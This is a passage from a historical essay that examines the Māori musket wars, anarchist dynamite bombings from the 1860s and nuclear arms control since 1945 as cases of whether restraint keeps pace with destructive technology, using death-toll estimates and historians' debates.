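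European collectors also wanted preserved tattooed heads. Māori had kept the heads of their own relatives and returned those of enemies as part of peace deals. Once traders offered a musket for two heads, captors tattooed and killed hundreds of people to sell their heads. The Sydney authorities banned this trade in the 1830s, though it probably continued.

Hepburn-Roper's *Firearms on the fringe of empire* (2022) uses cargo lists from Sydney newspapers to count more than 18,000 muskets shipped to New Zealand in the 1830s, about one for every four or five Māori. Most came from Birmingham.

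### Why tribes could not stay unarmed

A musket bought for defence could also be used to attack a neighbour. NZHistory describes how communities in the Bay of Islands first armed themselves against Hongi's hapū, and how the heavily armed northern tribes then attacked people further south who had few muskets or none. Those people had to buy guns or leave. Waikato tribes drove Te Rauparaha, a Ngāti Toa chief, out of his home at Kāwhia in 1822. He led his people and their allies south, and from 1827 they attacked tribes in the South Island. Ngāi Tahu, one of those tribes, sent two expeditions against them in 1833 and 1834.

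As in the race between two companies, each tribe was better off arming whatever its neighbours did, but a tribe that held back risked losing its land and freedom rather than its market. An agreement to stop buying guns would have needed the consent of many independent groups, and nobody could have searched every harbour or punished those who broke it. Utu made disputes harder to contain, because a defeated group sometimes took revenge on people who had no part in the original quarrel.

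The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, had given up warfare centuries earlier. In 1835 two tribes from Taranaki, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, invaded the islands, killed a few hundred Moriori and enslaved the survivors. The Moriori had kept the peace among themselves through a shared ban on killing, but the ban did not protect them from invaders who did not accept it.

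Ngāpuhi gained captives and mana (prestige) while they had most of the guns, so the race did not start as a coordination failure. It became one as the other tribes caught up. By then, tribes had put years of labour into weapons that gave none of them a lasting advantage, and nearly all would have been safer if none had bought any.

Elsewhere in Polynesia, similar contests helped create a common authority. Kamehameha used European weapons in uniting Hawaii by 1810, and Pond's *Martial arts* describes Tongan chiefs fighting for paramount power in civil wars that lasted until 1852. This fits Turchin and colleagues' finding that states tended to grow after new weapons spread. Hongi, however, almost never occupied the land of people he defeated. He wanted revenge for old wrongs, and his victories left New Zealand as divided as before.

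### Counting the dead

RNZ's best guess is that the wars killed 20,000 people. It estimates that 50,000 were directly affected, counting those killed, injured, enslaved or driven from their land. *Population changes, 1769–1840*, by the demographers Ian Pool and Tahu Kukutai in the national online encyclopedia Te Ara, suggests about 700 war deaths a year between 1810 and 1840, or 21,000 in all. Pond's review of Ron Crosby's *The Musket Wars* (1999) gives a much higher toll, possibly a third to a half of the population between 1815 and 1840. Some early writers claimed 60,000 to 80,000 deaths.

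The highest death tolls are hard to reconcile with the usual population estimates of 100,000 in 1769 and 70,000 to 90,000 in 1840. Even a very high birth rate could hardly have replaced 60,000 dead in twenty years while new diseases were also killing people.

The historian Angela Ballara found that writers had inflated the death tolls of individual battles. According to Rawiri Taonui's review of her 2003 book (*Taua*, New Zealand Books), she put the dead at Kaiapoi at 300 to 500, where others had reported more than 1,400, and those at Te Tōtara at 60 instead of 1,000. Missionaries exaggerated partly to win support for their work. Ballara also warned that empty land was not proof of mass death, because people often left a dangerous district and came back later. The area around modern Auckland was mostly deserted from 1825 to 1835 for this reason.

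War would have caused some of these deaths even without muskets. The historian James Rutherford, quoted in *New Zealand's Butcher's Bill* (2020), thought that wars before the musket had killed at least 400 people a year. If both his figure and Pool and Kukutai's are right, the musket era added about 300 deaths a year, or 9,000 over thirty years. Rutherford also estimated that battles between 1801 and 1840 killed at least 16% of the population, and probably 20%. For a population of 100,000, that is only 400 to 500 deaths a year, hardly more than his rate for wars before the musket.

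Any of these numbers could be badly wrong. Chapple (2019), in *Ongoing endeavour to establish NZ's 1769 population*, found that estimates of war deaths ranged from 300 to 2,000 a year and lacked a coherent method. He traces the usual population figure to a guess by Johann Forster, a naturalist who had spent only a short time in the thinly populated South Island. Based on comparisons with medieval Iceland and the Chatham Islands, Chapple thinks 200,000 or more Māori may have lived in New Zealand in 1769. If so, far more people died before 1840 than most historians think, and he suspects European diseases killed most of them.

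Disease killed more people than war on the conventional figures too. Pool and Kukutai estimate 4,000 deaths a year from all causes, so war accounted for roughly one in six. The steepest losses came after the wars had ended, and by 1896 only about 42,000 Māori were left (Te Ara, *Effects of colonisation on Māori*). But the two causes overlap, because war parties and refugees probably carried infections to places that ships had never visited.

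### Did the musket cause the wars?

Crosby treated the musket as the basic cause of the wars and the desire for revenge as the motive. Ballara argued that most of the wars would have happened without muskets, since they grew out of existing quarrels and followed Māori custom. Māori made long-distance expeditions before they had muskets, and some tribes with few guns still made them. The historian Tom Brooking doubted the musket's value in battle because it was slow to load and unreliable beyond about 50 metres.

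James Belich put much of the blame on the potato. It grew more easily than kūmara, the traditional sweet potato, and war parties could carry it long distances. Kūmara was tapu (sacred), which restricted who could grow it, but captives could tend potatoes while warriors were away. Reliance on kūmara had limited the length of campaigns, although nobody intended it as a restraint on war, and the potato removed much of that limit.

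Taonui replied that Ballara underrated the musket's effect when only one side had it. The timing supports him, since Ngāpuhi won their greatest victories soon after Hongi bought muskets, and their dominance faded as others acquired them. According to Te Papa, the national museum, the fear a musket caused was part of its power, which helps explain how an inaccurate weapon could drive defenders from a fortress.

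Older causes probably explain why people fought, while muskets and potatoes explain much of how far they travelled to fight and how many people they killed or captured. The theory that technology outruns restraint requires only that the new technology made the fighting more destructive, since the same quarrels can do much more harm when weapons improve. Ballara's argument would count against the theory if the death rate had barely changed, as Rutherford's figures suggest, but those figures are too rough to settle the question.

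### How the fighting subsided

Belich argues that the wars ended because everybody had acquired muskets and potatoes. Ngāpuhi had lost their dominance by 1825, and Māori learned to build pā with trenches, earthworks and heavier palisades that could withstand musket fire. Large battles became rare within a few years of Hongi's death in 1828. Serious fighting continued into the 1830s but declined during that decade, even as thousands more muskets arrived. We would expect this pattern if muskets encouraged war when only one side had them and discouraged it when both did.

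Tribes were now equally armed, and none could keep thousands of warriors away from home every year, because those men were also farmers and fishermen. Hongi's campaign against Rotorua in 1823 involved 3,000 men, but his next, in 1825, had only 350. In a book reviewed in New Zealand Books' *Guns and Utu*, Matthew Wright argues that exhaustion ended the wars and that customary limits on violence had weakened but survived.

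Customary peacemaking continued throughout. After Mātakitaki, Ngāpuhi released several high-ranking women, and Hongi's niece married the brother of the Waikato leader Te Wherowhero. The marriage brought peace between their hapū, although Te Wherowhero was leading attacks in the north by 1828.

Christianity gave people another way to end a feud. Wiremu Tāmihana, a chief who had fought in the 1820s, converted in the 1830s and became a pacifist whom even some former enemies respected. In 1834 Piripi Taumata-a-Kura, a Christian of the Ngāti Porou tribe, imposed rules of war that banned cannibalism and the killing of wounded prisoners. Missionaries had very few converts in 1825, so they do not deserve credit for the end of Ngāpuhi's dominance. Some had also helped to supply the muskets.

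British rule began after most of the fighting was over. Northern chiefs signed a declaration of independence in 1835 that invited the southern tribes to put aside their hostility, and many chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi with Britain in 1840. In 1845 an Anglican bishop and a British major persuaded a war party to call off an attack in South Taranaki. British authority could stop tribes from fighting, but it was also a danger to them. Britain began its own wars against some Māori that same year and later confiscated large areas of their land.

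Deterrence probably did more than restraint to end the large campaigns, since attacks became more dangerous before many people had changed their beliefs. But custom and Christianity better explain why a victor would spare a wounded prisoner or a defeated group would give up its claim to revenge, since fear of a well-defended pā accounts for neither. They probably also helped the peace to last.

### Dates, damage and the source of the guns

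| Fact | Muskets in New Zealand |
|---|---|
| Widely available | About 1820 in the far north, early 1830s in most of the country |
| First serious harm | 1818, when Ngāpuhi's large raids began |
| Restraint measurably reduced harm | Late 1830s, with no yearly death counts to confirm it |
| Damage in between | About 14,000 war deaths (plausibly 6,000 to 40,000), and perhaps 30,000 people injured, enslaved or displaced |

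The date of wide availability comes from a passage by Wright in *musket wars wright and ballara* (2009), which says that most warriors had a musket by the 1830s. The damage estimate applies Pool and Kukutai's yearly rate over twenty years, with Chapple's range around it, and includes people who might have died in war even without muskets. The restraint lag was therefore about twenty years, but it would be longer if deterrence alone caused the decline in the 1830s.

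The case strongly supports the premise that each party has a reason to defect, and gives some support to the premise that restraint is slow. It does not support the conclusion. Some communities were destroyed, but most tribes kept their chiefs and customs, and the population in 1840 was still at least 70% of the usual estimate for 1769. Wider access to muskets even seems to have made the country safer in the end. This was possible because one musket killed few people and trenches could stop its bullets, neither of which would be true of a weapon like Bostrom's easy nuclear bomb.

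Māori did not invent the musket, so their experience cannot show whether a society's inventions outrun its own restraint. Because the muskets came from abroad, Māori were also not the only people who could have limited the supply. The colonial government in Sydney could have stopped the shipments, but New Zealand whale and seal products alone made up 42% of the value of the port's exports in 1830, and muskets helped to pay for the wider trade. A ban in Sydney would also have left other sources open. An official despatch in *Historical Records of New Zealand* reported that American ships were visiting in large numbers too, and buying their supplies with "a few muskets and a little ammunition".

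## Dynamite and political bombers from the 1860s

Ngāpuhi sent about 3,000 warriors to Mātakitaki because muskets were of little use without an army. But a few people could carry dynamite into a parliament. Dynamite was the first modern test of whether states could cope when small groups had access to a powerful weapon, and many people at the time expected them to fail.

### A safer explosive

For centuries, black powder had been the only explosive anyone could buy. Nitroglycerine was much stronger, but it was hard to set off reliably and dangerous to move. The Swedish inventor Alfred Nobel developed a detonator that set it off reliably. He then made it safer to move by mixing it with kieselguhr, a fine earth made of fossilised algae, to produce a putty that workers could mould into sticks. He patented this mixture as dynamite in 1867.

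In December 1867, Fenians (Irish republicans who wanted to end British rule) tried to free a prisoner in London by blowing up the jail wall. They used at least 200 pounds of gunpowder and killed 12 people, but the prisoner did not escape. By 1884, Fenian bombers were leaving dynamite in travelling bags at London railway stations.

Lundström's *Alfred Nobel’s dynamite companies* counts 16 factories in 14 countries within ten years. Nobel could not control the supply because he had no patent protection in Germany for most of the 1870s, and competition soon pushed prices down. *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021) discusses a book by the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin, who found as many as 125 varieties of dynamite on sale. Governments hesitated to restrict a product that railway and mining companies wanted.

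Revolutionaries adopted dynamite within thirteen years of its patent. In February 1880 a Russian group called the People's Will set off dynamite beneath the dining room of the Winter Palace, missing Tsar Alexander II but killing eleven soldiers. The group killed him with homemade bombs the following year. Fenians based in the United States bombed British cities from 1881 to 1885. On their most famous day, in January 1885, bombs went off at almost the same time in the House of Commons, Westminster Hall and the Tower of London (Whelehan, *The Dynamiters*). The Commons chamber was empty, and few people were hurt. Many other Fenian bombs failed to explode, and the whole campaign killed four people.

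Anarchists, who wanted to abolish the state, saw dynamite as a replacement for mass revolt. The Italian anarchist Carlo Cafiero wrote in 1881 that the old method of insurrection was outdated and that tiny armed groups would replace it.

### Predictions of the end of states

Albert Parsons, one of the anarchists convicted after a bomb killed policemen in Chicago in 1886, told the court that dynamite spread power to everybody and made armies useless. Nobel had a different hope, and Live Science's *Happy Birthday, Dynamite* quotes his remark that his factories might end war sooner than peace congresses would.

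*The International Campaign Against Anarchist Terrorism, 1880–1930s* (Jensen, 2009) found that, with one or two exceptions, no sizeable conspiracy lay behind the anarchist attacks. Newspapers presented unrelated events as a single campaign, and both they and governments feared a worldwide plot to kill every ruler and destroy Western civilisation. In 1892 the Institute of International Law defined anarchist crimes as attacks on the foundations of all social order, not merely on one state. Bismarck in Germany and Crispi in Italy used the fear to pass laws that they turned against socialists, who did not support terrorism.

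Anarchists killed seven monarchs, presidents, prime ministers or royal consorts between 1894 and 1912, more than any other terrorist group Jensen knows of. None of the six states affected fell as a result. All seven victims were stabbed or shot. Early bombs were poor weapons for assassination, and those that the People's Will threw at Alexander II were reliable only within about a metre.

### How many people died

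Jensen first counted at least 160 people killed and about 500 injured by anarchists outside Russia between 1880 and 1914, with guns and daggers as well as bombs. In *Anarchist Terrorism and Global Diasporas, 1878–1914*, Jensen (2015) raised the count to more than 220 dead, or about six a year, and 750 injured. The later count covers two more years and includes attacks only alleged to be anarchist. By Ogburn's estimate, accidents in American industry killed more than a thousand times as many people between 1870 and 1910.

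The violence was far worse in Russia, where the revolution of 1905 temporarily broke the central government's authority. Political killers murdered about 4,000 people there in 1906 and 1907. The historian Anna Geifman attributes at least half of these deaths to anarchists. In his later paper, Jensen says more cautiously that the worldwide anarchist toll may exceed 1,000 once Russia is included. Barcelona also came close to civil war after 1918. Gunmen working for employers and for anarchists murdered more than 700 people there between 1919 and 1923, and anarchists were probably responsible for about half. Dynamite was also on sale in many peaceful countries, so the strength of the state seems to have mattered more than access to the explosive.

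The deadliest anarchist attack took place on Wall Street in New York on 16 September 1920, when a dynamite bomb packed with iron slugs killed 33 people and injured more than 200. Several historians suspect Mario Buda, a follower of the Italian anarchist Luigi Galleani, but nobody stood trial for the bombing.

### How governments responded

Britain passed laws against the criminal use of explosives in 1883, followed by Germany in 1884, Austria in 1885 and Belgium in 1886. During the 1890s France, Spain, Italy and other countries also punished people for encouraging attacks or belonging to anarchist groups.

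Police cooperation grew alongside the laws. London's police set up a Special Irish Branch in 1883 to deal with the Fenians, and it later prevented several anarchist bombings. In the mid-1890s France, Italy, Austria-Hungary and the German states made bilateral agreements to exchange information on anarchists. But not every country cooperated, and Spain emptied its prisons of penniless anarchists by pushing them over the border or putting them on leaky boats to England.

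In September 1898 an Italian anarchist killed Empress Elisabeth of Austria in Switzerland. Two months later, European governments met in Rome for the first international conference on terrorism. The French ambassador thought its final text was worthless, but police officials met secretly twice during the conference and agreed to share more information. The conference also encouraged countries to extradite people who killed heads of state, because many treaties had protected such killers as political offenders.

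Germany and Russia then led the effort for a secret protocol, which ten governments signed in St Petersburg in March 1904. It set rules for expelling anarchists and asked each country to create a central office to track them. Spain and Portugal joined within months, but France, Britain, Italy and the United States stayed out. The United States had no national police force to take part, and its Senate could not ratify a secret treaty in public. Italy feared that other countries would send thousands of anarchists home. These objections were more about law and domestic politics than about gaining by cheating, so the protocol is only weak evidence for the premise that each party to an agreement has a reason to defect.

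After Leon Czolgosz, an anarchist born in Michigan, assassinated President McKinley, the United States barred anarchist immigrants in 1903 and tightened the rule in 1907. Jensen examined 27 Italian anarchists involved in attacks and found that 15 had spent time abroad, but only three or four had become anarchists after leaving Italy. Border checks might therefore have stopped some known militants, but they could not have stopped people who attacked in their own country.

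Meanwhile, workers were gaining other ways to press their demands. Britain extended the vote in 1867 and 1884, and by 1900 its unions had more than twice as many members as Germany's. French anarchists moved into the unions from 1895. In Italy after 1900, Giovanni Giolitti's government tolerated unions and strikes, while Spanish governments and employers continued to fight them.

### What worked and what backfired

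Jensen gives most of the credit to political inclusion and to Giolitti's efforts to play down anarchist violence. Giolitti refused to pass special laws and treated attackers as delinquents or as mentally ill. When an attacker tried to kill the king in 1912, Giolitti kept the man's picture out of most newspapers. Good intelligence also helped. In 1906, Italian police found bombs beside a railway line shortly before the king was due to travel on it. Jensen could not find a specific attack that the Rome or St Petersburg agreements had stopped.

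In *The Terrorist Cell*, Osborne (2013) similarly argues that Irish bombing declined after 1896 because Home Rule, a plan for Irish self-government within the United Kingdom, had become popular and British spies had reached the top of the main Irish-American organisation.

*Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones* (Hammes, 2020), a review of Cronin's book, puts more weight on control of the explosive itself. Hammes writes that regulation reduced bombings in Europe, whereas the United States did not regulate explosives and had 216 bombings between 1867 and 1934. Most of the 1,291 bombings in Cronin's data happened within 150 miles of an explosives factory. That suggests supply mattered, although factories also tended to be near mines and industrial cities, where labour disputes were common. In the 1890s Spain also set heavy penalties for using explosives, but its bombings continued.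 Controls on supply probably helped, but they do not explain why Italy became calmer and Spain did not.

Harsh repression made things worse. After somebody bombed a religious procession in Barcelona in 1896, Spanish police tortured innocent anarchists. An Italian, Michele Angiolillo, saw one victim's scars in London and shot the Spanish prime minister in 1897. In France, President Carnot refused to spare an anarchist whose bomb in parliament had killed nobody, and another anarchist stabbed Carnot to death. Badly managed informers were also dangerous. The authorities in Barcelona paid Joan Rull to find bombs, but he was planting them himself.

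Dictatorships in Russia, Italy and Spain eventually crushed their anarchists, but the Soviet government alone killed vastly more people than anarchists ever had. This supports the concern that a state strong enough to stop every small group may be more dangerous than the groups.

### Have single attacks become deadlier?

The Wall Street bomb killed 33 people. A bomb in Oklahoma City killed 168 in 1995, and the hijackers who attacked New York on 11 September 2001 killed about 2,750. That is more than twelve times the number of deaths Jensen counted in 37 years of anarchist attacks outside Russia. These record death tolls suggest that attacks are becoming deadlier, but the record could also rise simply because there are more attacks.

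Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, studied 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. The death tolls had a heavy tail, meaning extreme events were rare but much more common than a bell curve would predict. Among attacks that killed at least ten people, an attack ten times as deadly was only about 25 times as rare.

They removed the New York attack from the data and estimated the probability of an attack that large over the forty years. It was between 11% and 35%, depending on which of several plausible curves they fitted, so the attack was unusual but not extremely unlikely.

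The typical attack showed little sign of changing. The number of deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, but the share that killed at least ten people stayed at around 8%. Data from before September 2001 also gave a similar estimate of the risk of a very large attack. The distribution of deaths per attack has such a heavy tail that twenty times as many attacks would make the largest one about eight times as deadly, even if weapons and methods stayed the same.

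Clauset and Woodard forecast a 19–46% chance, depending on the curve they used, of another attack on the scale of September 2001 between 2012 and 2021 if attacks continued at their 2007 rate. None happened, which was the more likely outcome under that forecast. However, the Islamic State killed up to 1,700 captured recruits at Camp Speicher in Iraq in 2014, and the Hamas-led attack on Israel in October 2023 killed about 1,200 people. Apart from September 2001, the worst attack in the earlier data had killed about 500.

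*Editorial* (Paddock, 2013) reports that other statisticians questioned both the choice of curves and the assumption that attacks are independent. The anarchist record supports the doubt about independence, because many attackers were copying or avenging earlier ones.

### Why a long calm proves little

The peace between great powers since 1945 is weak evidence of a lasting change, and so is a long period without a very deadly terrorist attack. Suppose that a certain kind of attack kills 10 people in an ordinary year, but about once a century it kills 10,000. Someone who kept records for fifty years would have a 60% chance of never seeing the large attack. If they missed it, they would estimate an average of 10 deaths a year. The true long-run average is about 110, because the rare attack adds about 100 deaths a year.

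The United States had a long calm of this kind. By Jensen's reckoning, the country had gone more than seventy years by 1994 without a terrorist attack deadlier than the Wall Street bomb. Two deadlier attacks followed by 2001.

### Dates, damage and self-spreading weapons

| Fact | Dynamite and political violence |
|---|---|
| Widely available | Mid-1870s |
| First serious harm | 1880, at the Winter Palace |
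| Restraint measurably reduced harm | About 1900 in much of western Europe, mid-1920s in most other places |
| Damage in between | About 650 deaths outside Russia, and from about 800 to several thousand in Russia |

The restraint lag was about 20 years in the countries that responded best and about 45 years elsewhere. The death toll covers anarchist attacks up to the 1920s, including those with guns and knives, so dynamite caused only part of it. Restraint may account for only part of the later decline, since prosperity returned to much of the world at the same time.

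This case supports the premise that destructive tools reach small groups but counts against the prediction of collapse. Small groups had access to dynamite for half a century before the violence subsided, and no state fell because of their bombs. Each mistake led to few deaths, so governments had time to abandon failed policies and try others.

Dynamite explodes once, so bombers who wanted to do much more damage needed more explosive or more attacks, and either gave the police more chances to catch them. An engineered virus could multiply after a single release. Even Giolitti's Italy, one of the best examples of successful restraint, did not stop the man who shot at the king in 1912. A society can survive an occasional shooting, but it might not survive the release of a contagious disease. Clauset and Woodard's curve is little help in judging that risk, because biological attacks of any size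 have been rare.

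## Nuclear weapons since 1945

On 6 August 1945, an American aircraft attacked Hiroshima with a single bomb that had the power of about 15,000 tonnes of TNT. Three days later, a second bomb destroyed much of Nagasaki. Estimates of the dead in the two cities range from 110,000 to 210,000.

No institution was ready for the atomic bomb in 1945. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president that April. No treaty covered the bomb, and no law settled who could order its use. On 10 August Truman told his cabinet that he had forbidden further atomic attacks without his approval, because the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. He could impose this limit alone within days, but any wider limit needed the agreement of rival states. They had still agreed on none by 1952, when the United States tested a hydrogen bomb nearly 700 times as powerful as the one it dropped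 on Hiroshima.

### Why the bomb stayed with states

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the fissile kind. The rest is chemically almost identical, so a bomb-maker has to separate the two by a tiny difference in weight. The alternative, plutonium, has to be made in a reactor and then extracted from intensely radioactive fuel at a specialised plant. Stephen Schwartz and colleagues calculated in *Atomic Audit* (1998) that more than four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's budget went to the two sites that made fissile material, and about 4% to the laboratory that designed the bombs.

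Designing a nuclear weapon was easier than obtaining the material for one. In 1964 an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no experience of weapons to design a bomb from published information, and within three years they had a design that experts thought would work. The cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and looked for uranium on an Australian sheep station, but never came close to building a bomb.

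Stealing nuclear material would be a shortcut to a bomb. In 1994, after the Soviet Union broke up, police in Prague seized nearly 3 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, far less than the tens of kilograms a simple uranium bomb needs. The United States then paid for better guards and locks at Russian nuclear storage sites.

Small groups lacked the bomb mainly because physics made it hard to build. If it had been as easy to make as in Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment, no institution of 1945 could have contained it. The barrier has fallen somewhat for states. Centrifuge plants are smaller and easier to hide than the wartime factories, and the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

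### The Baruch Plan

The United States proposed a worldwide authority of the kind von Neumann later thought impossible. A 1946 report, largely shaped by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, recommended that an international agency own or manage every dangerous activity, from mining uranium to running reactors. Any national plant doing such work would break the rules, so inspectors would not have to judge whether its purpose was peaceful.

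The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added that no country should be able to veto punishment for a violation, and that the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban atomic bombs, destroy existing ones within three months, and then discuss controls. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American approach, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

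Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. If the Americans disarmed first, the Soviet Union might build bombs in secret. If the Soviet Union opened its territory first, it would reveal its military sites to the only country that had atomic bombs. The United States tested two of them in the Pacific during the negotiations. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and Soviet scientists tested a bomb four years later.

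The US-Soviet nuclear arms race may not have been a coordination failure, because Stalin may have preferred a bomb to any ban that came with inspectors, and many in Washington expected the American lead to last longer than it did. By the time both governments could see what an arms race would involve, it had already begun.

The United States had about 300 warheads in 1950 and more than 31,000 in 1967. The Soviet Union later overtook it, and the world total peaked at about 70,000 in 1986. Schwartz and colleagues estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion on nuclear weapons up to 1996, in 1996 dollars.

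### Cuba and what followed

In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy's military chiefs urged him to bomb the sites and invade. They did not know that Soviet forces on the island already had nearly a hundred short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, and after thirteen days Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

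During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to send, decode and translate. In June 1963 their governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, the hotline, which they used during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. In August 1963 they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. Kennedy and Khrushchev had exchanged proposals for a test ban before the crisis, but the crisis helped to break the deadlock. The three governments also left the hardest issue, underground tests, out of the treaty, because verifying a ban on them would have required inspections on Soviet soil.

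The test ban reduced a harm that scientists could measure. The world's average radiation dose from fallout peaked in 1963 at about 5% of the natural background, and by 2000 it was about 0.2%. France and China, which had not signed, kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980.

That year Kennedy also warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return they received access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate on disarmament. Nine states have nuclear weapons today. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them.

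The treaty may deserve less credit than this suggests, because many members had never wanted a bomb, and American pressure and promises of protection restrained others. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) tried to allow for such differences statistically and still found that members were less likely to seek nuclear weapons.

Reductions took longer. Agreements in 1972 limited missiles and the defences against them, but the number of warheads kept growing. A 1987 treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles, nearly 2,700 of them, and a 1991 treaty made deep cuts in long-range forces. Liang and Kimball (2026), in *New START on the Brink*, credit these agreements for the fall in stockpiles since the Cold War. The end of the Cold War must also explain much of the fall. In 1991 the American and Soviet presidents withdrew thousands of short-range weapons through parallel announcements, without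 a treaty.

### Three near misses

On 27 October 1962, American destroyers near Cuba dropped small practice charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. The American crews did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine had lost contact with Moscow, and the heat on board was extreme. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer aboard, later recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered the torpedo made ready. Vasily Arkhipov, an officer of equal rank, helped calm him, and the submarine surfaced.

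The historian Svetlana Savranskaya compared the submariners' recollections with Soviet and American records. Another submarine captain on the mission doubted Orlov's story. In Arkhipov's own account, the danger came after B-59 had surfaced, when American aircraft fired nearby and Savitsky briefly believed he was under attack. Nobody can now establish how close Savitsky came to firing.

On 9 November 1979, screens at American command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and called off the alert within minutes. The alarm came from test data that had entered the live warning system, according to documents that the researcher William Burr published through the National Security Archive, a group that gets government records declassified.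 The air force moved such testing to a separate site. The following June, a faulty computer chip worth 46 cents produced more false alarms, and some bomber crews started their engines.

The third case may not have been a near miss. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence general, advised against responding in kind. An American review in 1990, declassified in 2015, concluded that the United States might have put relations with Moscow on a hair trigger without realising it. But the historian Simon Miles (2020), working from Eastern bloc archives, found no sign that Soviet leaders had expected an attack.

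### Luck or working safeguards

Chatham House, a London research institute, listed 13 cases in which nuclear weapons were nearly used in *Too Close for Comfort* (2014). The French analyst Bruno Tertrais replied in 2017 that hardly any had come close to a nuclear explosion, because several checks stood between each alarm and a launch. The 1979 alarm supports his view, since the officers followed their procedures and the sensors correctly showed no attack.

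The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that extra safeguards can create new dangers. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at a Wisconsin airfield turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer drove onto the runway, flashing his lights, to stop them.

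The survival record cannot settle the dispute. If each of Chatham House's 13 cases had carried a 1% chance of a nuclear explosion, the chance of avoiding an explosion in all 13 would have been 88%. At 5% each it would have been 51%, and at 10% it would have been 25%. We should therefore doubt very high estimates, but the record is only weak evidence for 1% over 5%, even before we allow for the bias that arises because only survivors can examine it.

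Safeguards also depend on the people using them. If three independent checks each catch nine false alarms in ten, only one in a thousand gets through. In a crisis the checks are no longer independent, because everybody already expects an attack. The officers of 1979 had little reason to expect one that morning, and they might have read the same screens differently in October 1962. Tertrais is persuasive about the peacetime false alarms but less so about B-59, where the outcome may have depended on which officers were aboard.

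### The norm against use

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued that fear of retaliation cannot fully explain this, because nuclear powers have fought, and sometimes lost to, enemies that could not retaliate. She found that American leaders increasingly regarded using nuclear weapons as something a civilised country does not do. Some resented this constraint. In March 1953, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed.

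Critics have offered more practical explanations. T. V. Paul sees a tradition rather than a taboo, which leaders respect because breaking it would damage their reputation and set a precedent. The weapons were also sometimes of little military use. In a secret 1967 study, scientists advising the Pentagon on Vietnam concluded that nuclear weapons would achieve little against troops scattered in forests and might encourage attacks on concentrated American bases. Moral reluctance and military doubts both discouraged nuclear use in that war, so it cannot show which mattered more.

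Survey experiments suggest that the public norm against using nuclear weapons is weak. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino (2013) asked Americans whether they preferred a nuclear or a conventional strike on a terrorist laboratory that was building a nuclear bomb. When the two were equally likely to succeed, about a fifth preferred the nuclear strike. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed, about half did. In 2017 Sagan and Valentino described a war with Iran in which an invasion would kill 20,000 American soldiers. More than half of respondents preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and nearly half still did when it would kill 2 million.

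Survey respondents do not have to give the order or live with the results. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery (2020) also found that support depended partly on how the questions were framed. Leaders and officials may be more cautious than voters. Reid Pauly (2018) studied records of Cold War games in which American officials and experts played out crises, and found that most were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. The norm may therefore be real but confined to a small group, which would make it more fragile because an election or a coup can replace those people quickly.

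### The end of New START

Ogburn's model leaves little room for institutions to catch up with technology and then fall behind again, as nuclear restraint has done more than once. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and that year exploded the largest bomb ever tested. The United States left the 1972 treaty on missile defences in 2002, and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles ended in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of violating it.

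New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The Republic reports that inspections stopped in 2020 because of Covid and never resumed. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, notes that when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, the two countries had no treaty limit on these weapons for the first time since 1972.

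Putin had offered to keep to New START's limits informally for a year. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Washington gave no formal answer and that President Trump wanted a better treaty. Russia's foreign minister then told parliament that Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did. Rivals can restrain each other this way, as in the repeated game between two companies, but only if each can see what the other does. The treaty's inspections and data exchanges had provided much of that information. In late September the Kremlin complained that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*.

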